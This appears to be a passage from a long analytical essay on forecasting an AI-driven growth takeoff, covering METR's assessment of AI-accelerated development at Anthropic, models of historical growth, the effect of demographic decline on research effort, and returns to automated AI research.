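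Whether AI caused the acceleration matters more for the forecast than the acceleration's exact size. If AI sped up its own development, the better AI that results should speed it up further. METR thinks AI may account for about 80 percent of the acceleration, in which case progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. EconoTimes reports, however, that METR found no decisive evidence and that Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

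Staff impressions don't settle the question. In informal polls, some respondents estimated that AI made people 12 times as productive, but METR gave these estimates little weight because respondents hadn't thought about them for long. It is also unclear how much a gain in staff productivity would speed up overall progress, since staff still have to wait for experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that people working five times as fast would double the pace of progress, and that the AI Futures Project's model would require them to work about eight times as fast. Anthropic's own estimate implied roughly 40 times. A true twelvefold gain would therefore more than double the pace by the first two estimates but fall far short of that by Anthropic's.

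METR also lists reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. The index covers only tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which makes any later pace look fast by comparison. But some growth rates rose again in the most recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR kept the right to state its overall conclusions and to disclose that they depended on removed material. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that Anthropic refused a small number of METR's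 requests for data.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but it is also what a company with a commercial interest in secrecy would say. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. According to Mother Jones, METR's critics reply that it still depends on the companies' cooperation for access.

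The next year of scores should provide a better test than the redacted pages. So far the index shows one change of pace, which either a feedback loop or a one-time improvement in Anthropic's methods could have produced. Anthropic's models should gain noticeably more than 29 points by late 2027 if AI is driving the acceleration, and about 29 or fewer if the cause was a single improvement.

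## Whether history shows steady acceleration or a few jumps

Forecasters agree that the world economy grows far faster now than it did in the ancient world. Roodman tested his hyperbolic equation against one with a constant growth rate, and the test firmly ruled out the constant rate. Forecasters disagree about how the rate rose. It may have risen gradually over thousands of years, jumped a few times between long steady periods, or changed only once, around the Industrial Revolution. Roodman's extrapolation to the 2040s relies on a gradual rise.

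### Hanson's three eras

The best-known model of jumps is in Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He divides two million years of world output into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own constant growth rate. A new way of making a living begins as a tiny part of the economy and grows at its own, faster rate. For a long time it hardly affects total output, but eventually it outgrows the old economy, and total output then grows at the new rate.

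Hanson fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output, mostly from DeLong's series. The table gives his preferred version.

| Era | Output doubles every | Overtakes the previous era in | Doublings of output it added | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | about 250 times |
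| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 so far | about 140 times |

For the era before hunting, Hanson used the growth of animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

To estimate the speed of a fourth era, he assumed the next speed-up would be as large as one of these three. Dividing 6.3 years by each gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. To estimate when it would begin, he assumed each era lasts for a similar number of doublings. Industry has added more doublings than hunting or farming did, so by that count the next era should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Using the roughly 16 doublings of brain size gives 2072 instead. A slightly different way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

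These answers depend on how many jumps there were. In another version, which fits almost as well, the Industrial Revolution is two smaller jumps, around 1730 and 1903. The next doubling time could then be from about three weeks to four years, and the possible dates run from 1963 to 2162.

The three eras fit the data much better than a hyperbolic curve, with an average error of 1.7 percent against 10 percent. That comparison isn't quite fair, because Hanson's model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. A better test is growth since he wrote. In 2020, when the model predicted industry would overtake farming, growth should have been halfway between their rates, or about 5.7 percent a year. Actual growth averaged 3.7 percent from 2000 to 2019. DeLong's series adds about 0.7 points a year for improvements in the quality of goods, but that explains only part of the gap.

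Roodman points out that Hanson's model, taken literally, implies that industry was already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, though it was too small to notice. He also found a probable error in Hanson's population figure for around 750,000 BCE. Hanson took the figure of half a million from the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss, but Weiss's assumptions of 34.5 million square kilometres and 0.28 people per square kilometre give nearly 10 million. That is more than the usual estimate for 10,000 BCE, so the growth rate of the hunting era is little more than a guess.

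The eras resemble the smooth curve in how growth rises with output. Output doubled 8.9 times during the hunting era, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. During the farming era, output doubled 7.6 times, and the growth rate then doubled 7.2 times. The growth rate therefore rose roughly in line with output to the power 0.9, which is close to von Foerster's formula, but it rose in steps. If the steps continued, each era would last about a hundredth as long as the one before, and all future eras would fit into a finite time, so a long enough series of jumps also ends in a singularity, as Roodman notes.

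### Where the smooth curve misses

Roodman tested his equation by fitting it only to data before a given date, simulating thousands of paths up to that date, and checking where actual GWP fell among them. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual GWP in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. GWP was again above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, even though the data used for those fits included the fast growth of the preceding decades. At all four dates tested since 1990, actual GWP was low compared with the simulations.

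If the equation were right, the 14 results would be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The chance of three in a row above the 90th percentile somewhere among the 14 would be about 1 percent. Roodman takes this as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

The equation also does badly on prehistory. When Roodman fitted it to data starting in 1 million BCE, it implied a 98 percent chance that humanity would never take off. With data starting in 10,000 BCE, which leaves out three very uncertain data points, that chance was practically zero.

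The low results since 1990 matter most for the forecast, for a reason given in the LessWrong post that warns against using Roodman's model to date AI. The model's median prediction for GWP growth in 2020 was about 7 percent, while the leading economies grow at about 2 percent. The growth rate has to double 1.8 times to go from 2 to 7 percent, and another 1.8 times to reach 24 percent, which is close to explosive growth. Measured in doublings, the model therefore starts halfway between the leading economies' current growth rate and near-explosive growth.

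On a hyperbolic curve with Roodman's B of 0.55, growth takes about 65 years to rise from 2 to 7 percent but only 18 years to rise from 7 to 24 percent. In the post, adjusting the model to start from 2 percent growth moved the median date for 30 percent growth from 2043 to about 2110 or later. Starting from 3.5 percent, the recent world average, moved it to about 2075. The second adjustment is fairer because the model describes world output, though part of world growth comes from poorer countries catching up and can't last.

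### One transition instead of many

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a long post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel (2020) argued that a single slow transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well as a hyperbolic curve. Growth clearly rose in those centuries, so any curve that bends upwards will fit a record that includes them. Kremer's explanation implies that growth was already accelerating long before then, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence for that.

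Garfinkel estimated B from population data ending in 1700 and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data neither show nor rule out acceleration before 1700. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly argued against a B of 1, when any value above zero leads to a singularity. The top of Garfinkel's range is close to Roodman's estimate.

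Another commenter defended the acceleration with a calculation. If the economy grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have made it 13,000 times larger. Nobody thinks it grew nearly that much, so growth must have been slower before the year 1. Kremer's population figures show when growth sped up.

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
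|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000 BCE to 1 CE | 5 to 170 | 0.07% |
| 1 to 1500 | 170 to 425 | 0.06% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 425 to 610 | 0.18% |
| 1700 to 1800 | 610 to 900 | 0.39% |

Growth sped up around 5000 BCE and again after 1500. It didn't speed up in the 6,500 years in between, although population rose 85-fold. With a B of 0.55, growth should have been roughly three times as fast after the year 1 as in the 5,000 years before. Plagues and the fall of Rome may have hidden an underlying acceleration, but on these figures jumps describe the period better than a smooth curve.

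Garfinkel thinks growth worked differently in farming societies. They got their energy from plants and animals, few people could read, and hardly anyone did organised research. He cites the historian Robert Allen, who argues that trade made English wages unusually high while coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that saved labour. Some of the growth after 1500 also came from the lucky arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas.

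The commenter replied that a long list of separate causes makes a sudden jump less likely, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel suggested that the causes may have triggered one another, but admitted that such explanations are never fully satisfying. Roodman accepts that growth may accelerate in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that all such episodes are in the past.

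### Five regions cut off from one another

Kremer's other test doesn't need estimates of growth rates. When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the populations of five regions from one another: Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and tiny Flinders Island near Tasmania. The larger regions held more people, so on Kremer's theory they should have advanced further.

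By about 1500, the five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by initial population. Eurasia had iron tools and ocean-going ships. The Americas had farming and cities. Mainland Australians lived by foraging, Tasmanians foraged with simpler tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The probability of five regions falling into this order by chance is 1 in 120.

However, large regions differ from small ones in more than population. Eurasia had more wild plants and animals suitable for farming. The geographer Jared Diamond argues that crops and inventions spread easily between east and west, where climates are similar, but slowly between north and south, as in Africa and the Americas. Small groups can also lose skills when the few people who have them die, which could explain Tasmania's simpler technology even if people there invented things as often as people elsewhere.

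The test is good evidence that size helps, but it can't show whether growth accelerates smoothly. The regions would rank the same way if progress came in jumps and the larger regions jumped first. Fitting a growth curve to each region separately would be more informative. Roodman considered this but decided the data for Africa and the Americas were too poor for this.

### Where the ancient figures come from

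Most of these arguments rest on one book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy and Jones joked that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." When two datasets agree about the ancient world, it is often because one copied the other. Kremer used the *Atlas* figures for most dates between 10,000 BCE and 1900. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that Maddison also drew heavily on them for the years before 1500.

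The evidence behind the population estimates is thin. According to Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and estimates for the Americas in 1492 by a factor of twenty. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

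An error in the population estimate for a single date can create a false acceleration or hide a real one. The next table keeps Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE and changes only the population in the year 1. One widely used database gives that year's population an uncertainty of 75 percent either way, so even 300 million is just possible.

| Population in 1 CE | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 |
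|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 230 million | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 300 million | 0.043% | 0.023% |

The acceleration disappears at 230 million, and growth slows at 300 million. Roodman's check on his data wouldn't reveal this problem, because he raised or lowered all the ancient figures together, which left the pattern among them largely intact.

The data could also be biased towards Hanson's eras. Book and Sword says that McEvedy and Jones tended to assume exponential growth and choose numbers to match. If so, the steady growth in the long middle stretch of Kremer's series may partly reflect their assumption.

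Estimates of income add further errors. DeLong calculated ancient incomes from the link he observed between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He estimates that income per person rose by about a fifth between 1 and 1000 CE, whereas Maddison estimates that it fell slightly. In Roodman's series, income falls between 1300 and 1400 because he assumed it moved with population, but historians think Europeans became richer after the Black Death.

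Archaeologists can estimate population growth without the *Atlas* by counting radiocarbon-dated remains from each period, on the assumption that more people leave more remains. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2015) found that early farmers in Europe multiplied no faster than foragers in North America at the same time, which counts against a jump at the start of farming. But other radiocarbon studies that Garfinkel collected show growth surging in several regions when intensive farming began. He thinks there is about a one in three chance that such data can't help settle the question.

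### A hyperbola that begins in 1700

In a more recent study, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) found both gradual acceleration and a jump. Yakovenko plotted one divided by population against time, so that hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity.

Population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, then slightly faster than exponentially until about 1700, on a curve with a singularity in 3130. Around 1700 the speed of growth roughly quadrupled, and population followed a new curve with a singularity in 2030. Von Foerster's formula therefore describes only about three centuries of history. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, although Garfinkel notes that coal didn't matter much to growth until the nineteenth century.

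Since 2000, population has been below the new curve. Yakovenko therefore replaced T, the years remaining until the singularity, with √(T² + 32²), which never reaches zero. The revised curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 instead of reaching a singularity.

Yakovenko's forecast peak is almost certainly too low, since population had already reached about that level in 2025 and was still growing by 0.8 percent a year. His formula also makes the decline a mirror image of the rise, returning population by 2062 to its 1998 level of about 5.8 billion. Even the UN's low-fertility scenario has 8.9 billion people in 2053. Yakovenko's description of the past is more useful than his forecast, though it relies on a database that fills gaps between the same few ancient estimates.

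Some economists doubt that growth is exponential even between jumps. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) found that productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, not the same percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found the same pattern across countries and periods. If they are right, productivity growth of 1 percent a year would fall to half a percent over the next century without another jump.

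### What each reading implies for a takeoff date

| Reading of history | Implied date of explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Smooth hyperbolic curve | 2040s from the size of the economy, 2070s or later from its growth rate |
| Repeated jumps | Any time up to about 2160, then very fast |
| One transition around the Industrial Revolution | None |
| Constant yearly gains with rare increases | None, and growth slows until the next increase |

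If growth comes in jumps, GWP figures would give almost no warning of the next one. In Hanson's example, a new era with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6 percent, from, say, 3 percent a year to 3.2 percent. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He doesn't claim to know the date, and three or four past eras are too few to estimate it well.

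A forecaster who expects jumps should therefore look for a small part of the economy that is growing much faster than the rest. Hanson's past example is science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. A commenter on Garfinkel's post gives a possible future example, an automated sector that doubles every year or two. Such a sector would add about five percentage points to growth once it made up a tenth of the economy.

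If there was only one transition, the long-run record gives no reason to expect another at any particular time. An AI takeoff would still be possible, but the case for one would have to come from evidence about AI.

The evidence favours jumps over a smooth curve, and the Industrial Revolution is the only jump that is clear in the data. The long-run record therefore shows that growth can change a great deal within a few generations, but it can't support a date as precise as the 2040s.

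## Whether demographic decline can delay an AI takeoff

A smaller population could delay an AI takeoff by leaving fewer people to do the research. The length of the delay depends mainly on how far away the takeoff would otherwise be, because a fall in births takes decades to reach the research workforce. If AI is a few years from doing AI research without people, as several forecasts based on AI trends imply, falling birth rates will make almost no difference. If that point is fifty years away and people do the research until then, the delay could be decades.

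### How long a fall in births takes to matter

A child born today will start doing research in about 25 years, so the people who will begin research careers in 2040 are already at school. If births fell suddenly and permanently by 20 percent, and research careers lasted 40 years, the number of researchers wouldn't change for 25 years. Each year after that, the oldest fortieth of the workforce would retire and a smaller group of newcomers would replace them. The workforce would be 5 percent smaller 35 years after the drop in births, and wouldn't be 20 percent smaller until 65 years after it.

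However, earlier falls in births are taking effect now. American fertility began to drop sharply in the mid-2000s, so fewer people will soon be reaching adulthood each year, as the demographer Steven Ruggles points out in Mint's *The next labor crisis may be too few workers*.

Fewer births also affect the economy in other ways. The table counts from the year in which births fall.

| Effect of fewer births | When it begins | Likely effect on takeoff |
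|---|---|---|
| Less public spending on children | Within a few years | Slightly earlier, if anything |
| Fewer customers | Mostly after 20 years | Later |
| Scarcer young workers | After 20 years | Earlier, if firms automate |
| Older workers and more retired people per worker | Gradually after 20 years | Unclear |
| Fewer researchers | After 25 years | Later |

Dagens PS's *Färre barn kan ge högre löner* describes a Swedish government inquiry that expects having fewer children to save public money on childcare and schools at first, then weaken the tax base once the smaller groups reach working age. By then a larger share of the population will need care, which is harder to automate than factory work. In an interview summarised by The Freedom Frequency, Fernández-Villaverde expects pensions and health care to crowd out spending on roads, schools and defence, because retired people will dominate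 elections. Public research budgets could shrink for the same reason, but AI research is less exposed because private companies pay for most of it.

Fewer customers could weaken the incentive to invent. The economics blogger Noah Smith cites a 2004 study by Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, who found that population growth led drug companies to innovate more. This effect is probably weaker for AI companies for now, because they can still find many new customers and uses in a population that isn't growing.

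Ageing may also change the share of income that people save, though economists disagree about whether that share would rise or fall. Saving matters for a takeoff in output because it pays for the machines. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for explosive growth, if ageing cut saving from 20 to 15 percent of output, the price of an AI worker would have to fall further, from $15,000 to about $10,000. If chip prices kept falling at their recent rate, that would take about another year and a half.

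A shortage of young workers could bring a takeoff forward, because when wages rise, replacing a worker with a machine saves more money. Ruggles expects an unprecedented labour shortage to give firms a huge incentive to adopt AI.

### How much a slower research effort delays takeoff

The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't forecast a date. Suppose takeoff needs a fixed amount of further research effort, and count one unit as a year of research at today's level. If effort grows at a rate g, the total over T years is

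total effort = (e^(gT) − 1) / g

where e is about 2.718. If effort grows by 4 percent a year and takeoff is ten years away, takeoff needs 12.3 units. Now suppose demographic decline cuts growth in effort to 1 percent a year. Reaching 12.3 units then takes 11.6 years, a delay of 1.6 years. A takeoff fifty years away needs 160 units, which take 95 years at the slower rate, a delay of about 45 years.

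| Years to takeoff if effort grows 4% a year | Delay if it grows 1% a year | Delay if it shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 5 | 5 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 1.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 20 | 6.7 years | 17 years |
| 50 | 45 years | Takeoff never happens |

Over short periods, the delay is roughly half the fall in the growth rate multiplied by the square of the number of years to takeoff, so a takeoff twice as far away is delayed about four times as long. The slowdown takes time to build up. Effort is only 3 percent lower after one year but a quarter lower after ten.

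The last cell follows from the same arithmetic as Jones's ceiling on technology. If effort shrinks by 1 percent a year, all future research adds up to only 100 units. A takeoff that would otherwise have been more than about forty years away requires more than 100 units, so it would never happen.

The table assumes that growth in effort drops immediately, which exaggerates the effect of a fall in births now. If effort kept growing by 4 percent for 25 years and then slowed to 1 percent, a takeoff ten or twenty years away would not be delayed. One fifty years away would be delayed by 11 years instead of 45.

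In most places, growth in research employment has also slowed less so far than in the illustration. It has fallen about as much in Japan, but by only 1.1 percentage points in the United States. A drop of 1.1 points from 4 percent would delay a takeoff ten years away by six months, and one fifty years away by about ten years.

### Research effort that does not depend on births

The share of people who do research can't rise forever, but a small field can keep recruiting from larger ones for a long time. Suppose one researcher in a hundred works on AI, and the total number of researchers shrinks by 1 percent a year. After twenty years there are 18 percent fewer researchers, but if two in a hundred work on AI by then, the number of AI researchers has risen by 64 percent.

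When researchers move into AI, the fields they leave slow down. This matters more for a takeoff in economic output than for one in AI research, because explosive growth would also need better robots, materials and power supplies. Similarly, recruiting researchers from abroad can help one country while the world's population shrinks, but it adds to world research only if they couldn't have done equally useful work at home.

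AI tools can add effort much faster than recruitment can. In *The Fertility Crash Will Make the World a Small Town*, Cowen (2026) observes that the number of AI systems per person is rising rapidly just as populations begin to shrink. He suggests that billions of AI agents could eventually work alongside far fewer people, but he expects many jobs to still need people, especially those involving complicated physical work or persuasion.

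The three-field example of Davidson and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much AI would have to contribute. If AI does a share f of the research,

growth in effort = (1 − f) × growth in human effort + f × growth in AI capacity

Trammell and Korinek give a doubling time of ten months for the computing power of Nvidia's chips, which is growth of 83 percent a year in the units used here. If human effort grows by 1 percent a year, AI has to do a little under 4 percent of the research to bring total growth back to 4 percent. This ignores software improvements, which would lower the share, but it also assumes that all the extra computing goes into useful research. Computing power can't keep growing this fast for fifty years, so the calculation is more useful for the next decade than for the second half of the century.

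Losing the same number of human researchers also causes a shorter delay when AI supplies most of the growth. If AI tools raise growth in effort to 30 percent a year and demographic decline then lowers that rate by three percentage points, a takeoff ten years away is delayed by nine months, compared with 1.6 years in the illustration. A takeoff twenty years away is delayed by 1.8 years, compared with 6.7.

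### Growth in countries with fewer births

These calculations assume that fewer people means less progress. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), tests that assumption against seventy years of data and finds that economies with lower birth rates did at least as well as others.

The team compared birth rates in 1950 across 107 countries with the growth of output per working-age adult from 1970 to 2020. They used birth rates instead of workforce growth because prosperity can enlarge the workforce by attracting migrants and helping people live longer, but growth after 1970 can't have caused births in 1950. They also allowed for differences in income and in the numbers of younger and older adults in 1970. They made a similar comparison of wages in 722 local labour markets in the United States, using birth rates from 1940.

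Across countries, one fewer birth per hundred people in 1950 was associated with about 26 percent more output per working-age adult by 2020, or nearly half a percentage point of extra growth a year. That is a moderate difference, since the world rate fell from 3.78 births per hundred people in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, according to NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026). In the American labour markets, the same difference in 1940 was associated with about 16 percent higher wages by 2020.

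Output per working-age adult hardly differed between countries with more and fewer births until the smaller cohorts reached working age. It then pulled ahead in the countries with fewer births, and the gap widened for decades, which fits the idea that births affected growth. Total output was no lower in these countries, so higher output per worker seems to have made up for having fewer workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues think firms responded to the shortage of young workers by adopting labour-saving technology. In countries with lower birth rates, high-tech goods made up a larger share of exports and computing a larger share of patents. Productivity was about 16 percent higher thirty years after the smaller generations started work. Automation patents also rose, but the increase was statistically clear only in the first decade. The team found little evidence that more schooling, more women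 in work or a faster move out of farming explained the results.

Fewer births make a population both smaller and older, so the team used deaths in the Second World War to separate the two effects. Most of the military dead were young men, while civilians of all ages died. Across 31 countries, losing 1 percent of the population in military deaths was associated with about 10 percent higher output per person in 1985. Losing 1 percent in civilian deaths was associated with about 4 percent lower output per person, although that estimate is within the margin of error. The team concludes that the shortage of young workers, rather than the smaller population, raised growth.

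That conclusion is less reassuring if the world's population keeps shrinking. If birth and death rates stay constant, the mix of ages in a shrinking population eventually settles, and young workers stop becoming scarcer relative to older ones. The push towards automation would then level off while the population continued to fall. But the wartime test is weak evidence for either effect, because the 31 countries also differed in how much of their industry the war destroyed and how they rebuilt it.

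### Why a shrinking world may be different

Smith doubts the comparison between countries because the effect shrinks when the team accounts for other differences between them. When they account for education, urbanisation and region together, the 26 percent gain falls to about 4 percent, which they can't distinguish from zero. Over 25-year periods, the gain falls by about half and is on the edge of statistical significance. Smith suspects that differences the team didn't measure, such as the quality of institutions, explain much of the rest.

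The size of the original estimate supports that suspicion. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the estimated effect would account for 74 percent of the difference in growth between the United States and Mexico over fifty years, leaving only about a quarter for schools, courts, trade and everything else.

Smith also warns against reading too much into the result for total output. The 50-year estimate has such a wide margin of error that one fewer birth per hundred people could have lowered output by a fifth or raised it by nearly a third. But the estimates over 25-year periods are more precise and lean towards a small gain, so the evidence against a large loss is better than Smith suggests.

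The wage results hold up better when the team adds other factors, but Smith objects that American cities aren't separate economies. A company that patents a robot in Boston can also install it in Gary, Indiana. Talented people also moved to places like Boston and San Francisco after 1970, and high-value industries followed them. These cities had low birth rates in 1940, so their wages might have risen faster even if birth rates had no effect.

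The same problem is more serious when the question is how fast the whole world makes progress. Suppose two countries both use every new idea found anywhere, and one has fewer births than the other. If a worldwide shortage of researchers halves the flow of new ideas, growth slows equally in both. The gap between them stays the same, so nobody could detect the slowdown by comparing them. Acemoglu and colleagues use a statistical method that removes anything that affects all countries equally in a given period.

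Their evidence can therefore show that a country short of young workers adopts machines faster than its neighbours, but not how quickly anyone invents better machines when populations shrink everywhere. The team says its results are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth. The results don't rule out Kremer's and Jones's models, though, because progress in those models depends on everyone who contributes to a shared stock of ideas.

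For *Niedrige Geburtenrate hatte keinen Effekt auf das Wirtschaftswachstum* (2026), Germany's Science Media Center, which collects expert comments for journalists, asked the economists Prettner, Kuhn and Ludwig about the study. They disagreed about how convincing the historical evidence was and doubted that it applied to present conditions. Prettner considered the methods very careful and the main result plausible. He added that earlier studies had found other ways for ageing countries to make up for low birth rates, such as educating smaller generations better and getting more people into work.

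Past declines were also much gentler than those some countries now face. Smith quotes Fernández-Villaverde's calculation that a fertility rate of 1.56 children per woman leaves about 40 percent of the population after a century, while a rate of 0.75 leaves about 3.5 percent. The data since 1950 include no decline like the second case. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that the coming changes are outside the range of their evidence.

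Smith sees a further tension with Acemoglu's earlier prediction that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.53 percent over ten years. Automation that weak couldn't replace many missing workers. Very large productivity gains, by contrast, might lead firms to lay people off even as the workforce shrinks, Acemoglu told Mint. That would end the labour shortage that encouraged automation in the past. Investment may also respond differently in the age of AI, according to a summary of the study from MIT.

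### The case that a shrinking population cancels AI's gains

The Business Times' *The AI boom has a fertility problem* argues that population decline will cancel much of AI's benefit even if AI proves as important as electricity. The argument concerns output and the cost of supporting retired people, so it bears mainly on explosive growth. If the workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year and about 60 percent of income goes to labour, output growth falls by roughly 0.6 percentage points at first. This would cancel more than half the gain if AI adds one percentage point to growth.

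But if AI adds ten percentage points to growth, the same decline cancels only 6 percent of the gain. The comparison with electricity therefore assumes much of what it is meant to show, because American growth stayed near 2 percent a year while electricity spread through the economy. The argument gives good reason to doubt that ordinary technological progress will easily overcome population decline, but it isn't evidence that AI will be an ordinary technology.

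Caixin Global's *The AI Economy Is Accelerating the Global Baby Bust* (2026) makes the stronger claim that innovation depends on the number of people and that AI doesn't change this. If some essential part of research always needs a person, more AI systems can't fully replace a shrinking supply of researchers. This limit would matter a great deal over a century but less over the next decade, because AI can take over much of the other work and free people for that part. AI agents already complete some research tasks on their own, so the amount of research that needs a person is falling.

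Caixin Global also argues that the AI economy is lowering birth rates. If so, AI would increase the need for further AI progress, because it would have to make up for more missing people. Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, thinks AI makes long-run fertility almost impossible to forecast. This uncertainty affects a takeoff forecast only at distant dates, because even a baby boom in 2030 would produce no new researchers until about 2055.

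### When demography should move the date

Demographic decline justifies delaying a forecast takeoff date by years only if the takeoff would otherwise be at least ten or twenty years away and people would do most of the research until then. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research around 2030 can ignore birth rates, because even if human research effort suddenly stopped growing, the delay would be a few months at most.

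The adjustment is larger for a forecaster who expects takeoff in 2051 and doubts that AI will do much research before then. If demographic decline cut growth in research effort from 4 percent to 2.5 percent from now on, the date would move to about 2055. A cut to 1 percent would move it to about 2062. The adjustment should be smaller if AI research can keep recruiting from other fields, and zero if spending on people and AI tools keeps total effort growing at 4 percent.

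A shortage of builders and technicians could delay a takeoff in output even if AI research is on schedule, so forecasts of that takeoff need a separate adjustment. The same shortage would also make robots more profitable, and the evidence doesn't show which effect would be larger.

Birth rates matter most if AI progress stalls before AI can do research alone. After a stall from the 2030s to the 2060s, fewer young people would be available to restart the work, and each further decade without a breakthrough would leave even fewer.

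## Whether diminishing returns and bottlenecks would stop the acceleration

If AI could do AI research without people, a shortage of researchers would no longer limit progress, but progress wouldn't necessarily keep accelerating. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could then improve the software further, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last. Research also needs computing power, time and, for now, human judgement. Current estimates put this feedback loop close to the point where it would speed itself up, but their error ranges extend well to either side.

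### The threshold for a software loop

Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed number of chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Whether the next doubling comes sooner depends on how much more work it takes. This is measured by the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

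For software efficiency to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

When r is 1, the extra work and the extra researchers cancel out, and every doubling takes the same time. When r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much work as the last but takes 11 percent less time. When r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much work and takes 35 percent longer. In the table, the first doubling takes one year.

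| Doubling | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.7 months | 16.2 months |
| 3rd | 9.5 months | 21.7 months |
| 4th | 8.5 months | 29.3 months |
| 5th | 7.6 months | 39.4 months |
| 10th | 4.2 months | 14.5 years |

If r stayed at 1.2, software efficiency would double infinitely many times in about nine years. But r would eventually drop below 1, because software can't become infinitely efficient. With r at 0.7, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. Progress could still jump when AI takes over the research, because there would suddenly be many more researchers, and r would determine whether progress then sped up or slowed down.

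### Estimates of r

The most relevant estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent ranges are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third lies entirely above 1.

Estimates of r vary widely across other kinds of software. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) puts r at 0.825 for computer chess, which has the best data. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) list 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. They conclude that r for AI software is around 1 and possibly slightly higher. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025)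 also treats the software evidence as inconclusive.

All these figures depend on rough measures of research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas helped. Growth in computing power may also have inflated r. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains on big training runs than on small ones, so some of what looks like better software may come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low.

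Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's averages to calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation, starting from a first doubling of 4.5 months. The averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress 2.6-fold, which is hard to believe because researchers often duplicate one another's work. In the next table, the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, but doubling the number of researchers only doubles the pace.

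| r | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | 14 months |
| 1.4 | 23 months |
| 1.2 | 3 years |
| 1.05 | 10 years |
| 1 or less | Never |

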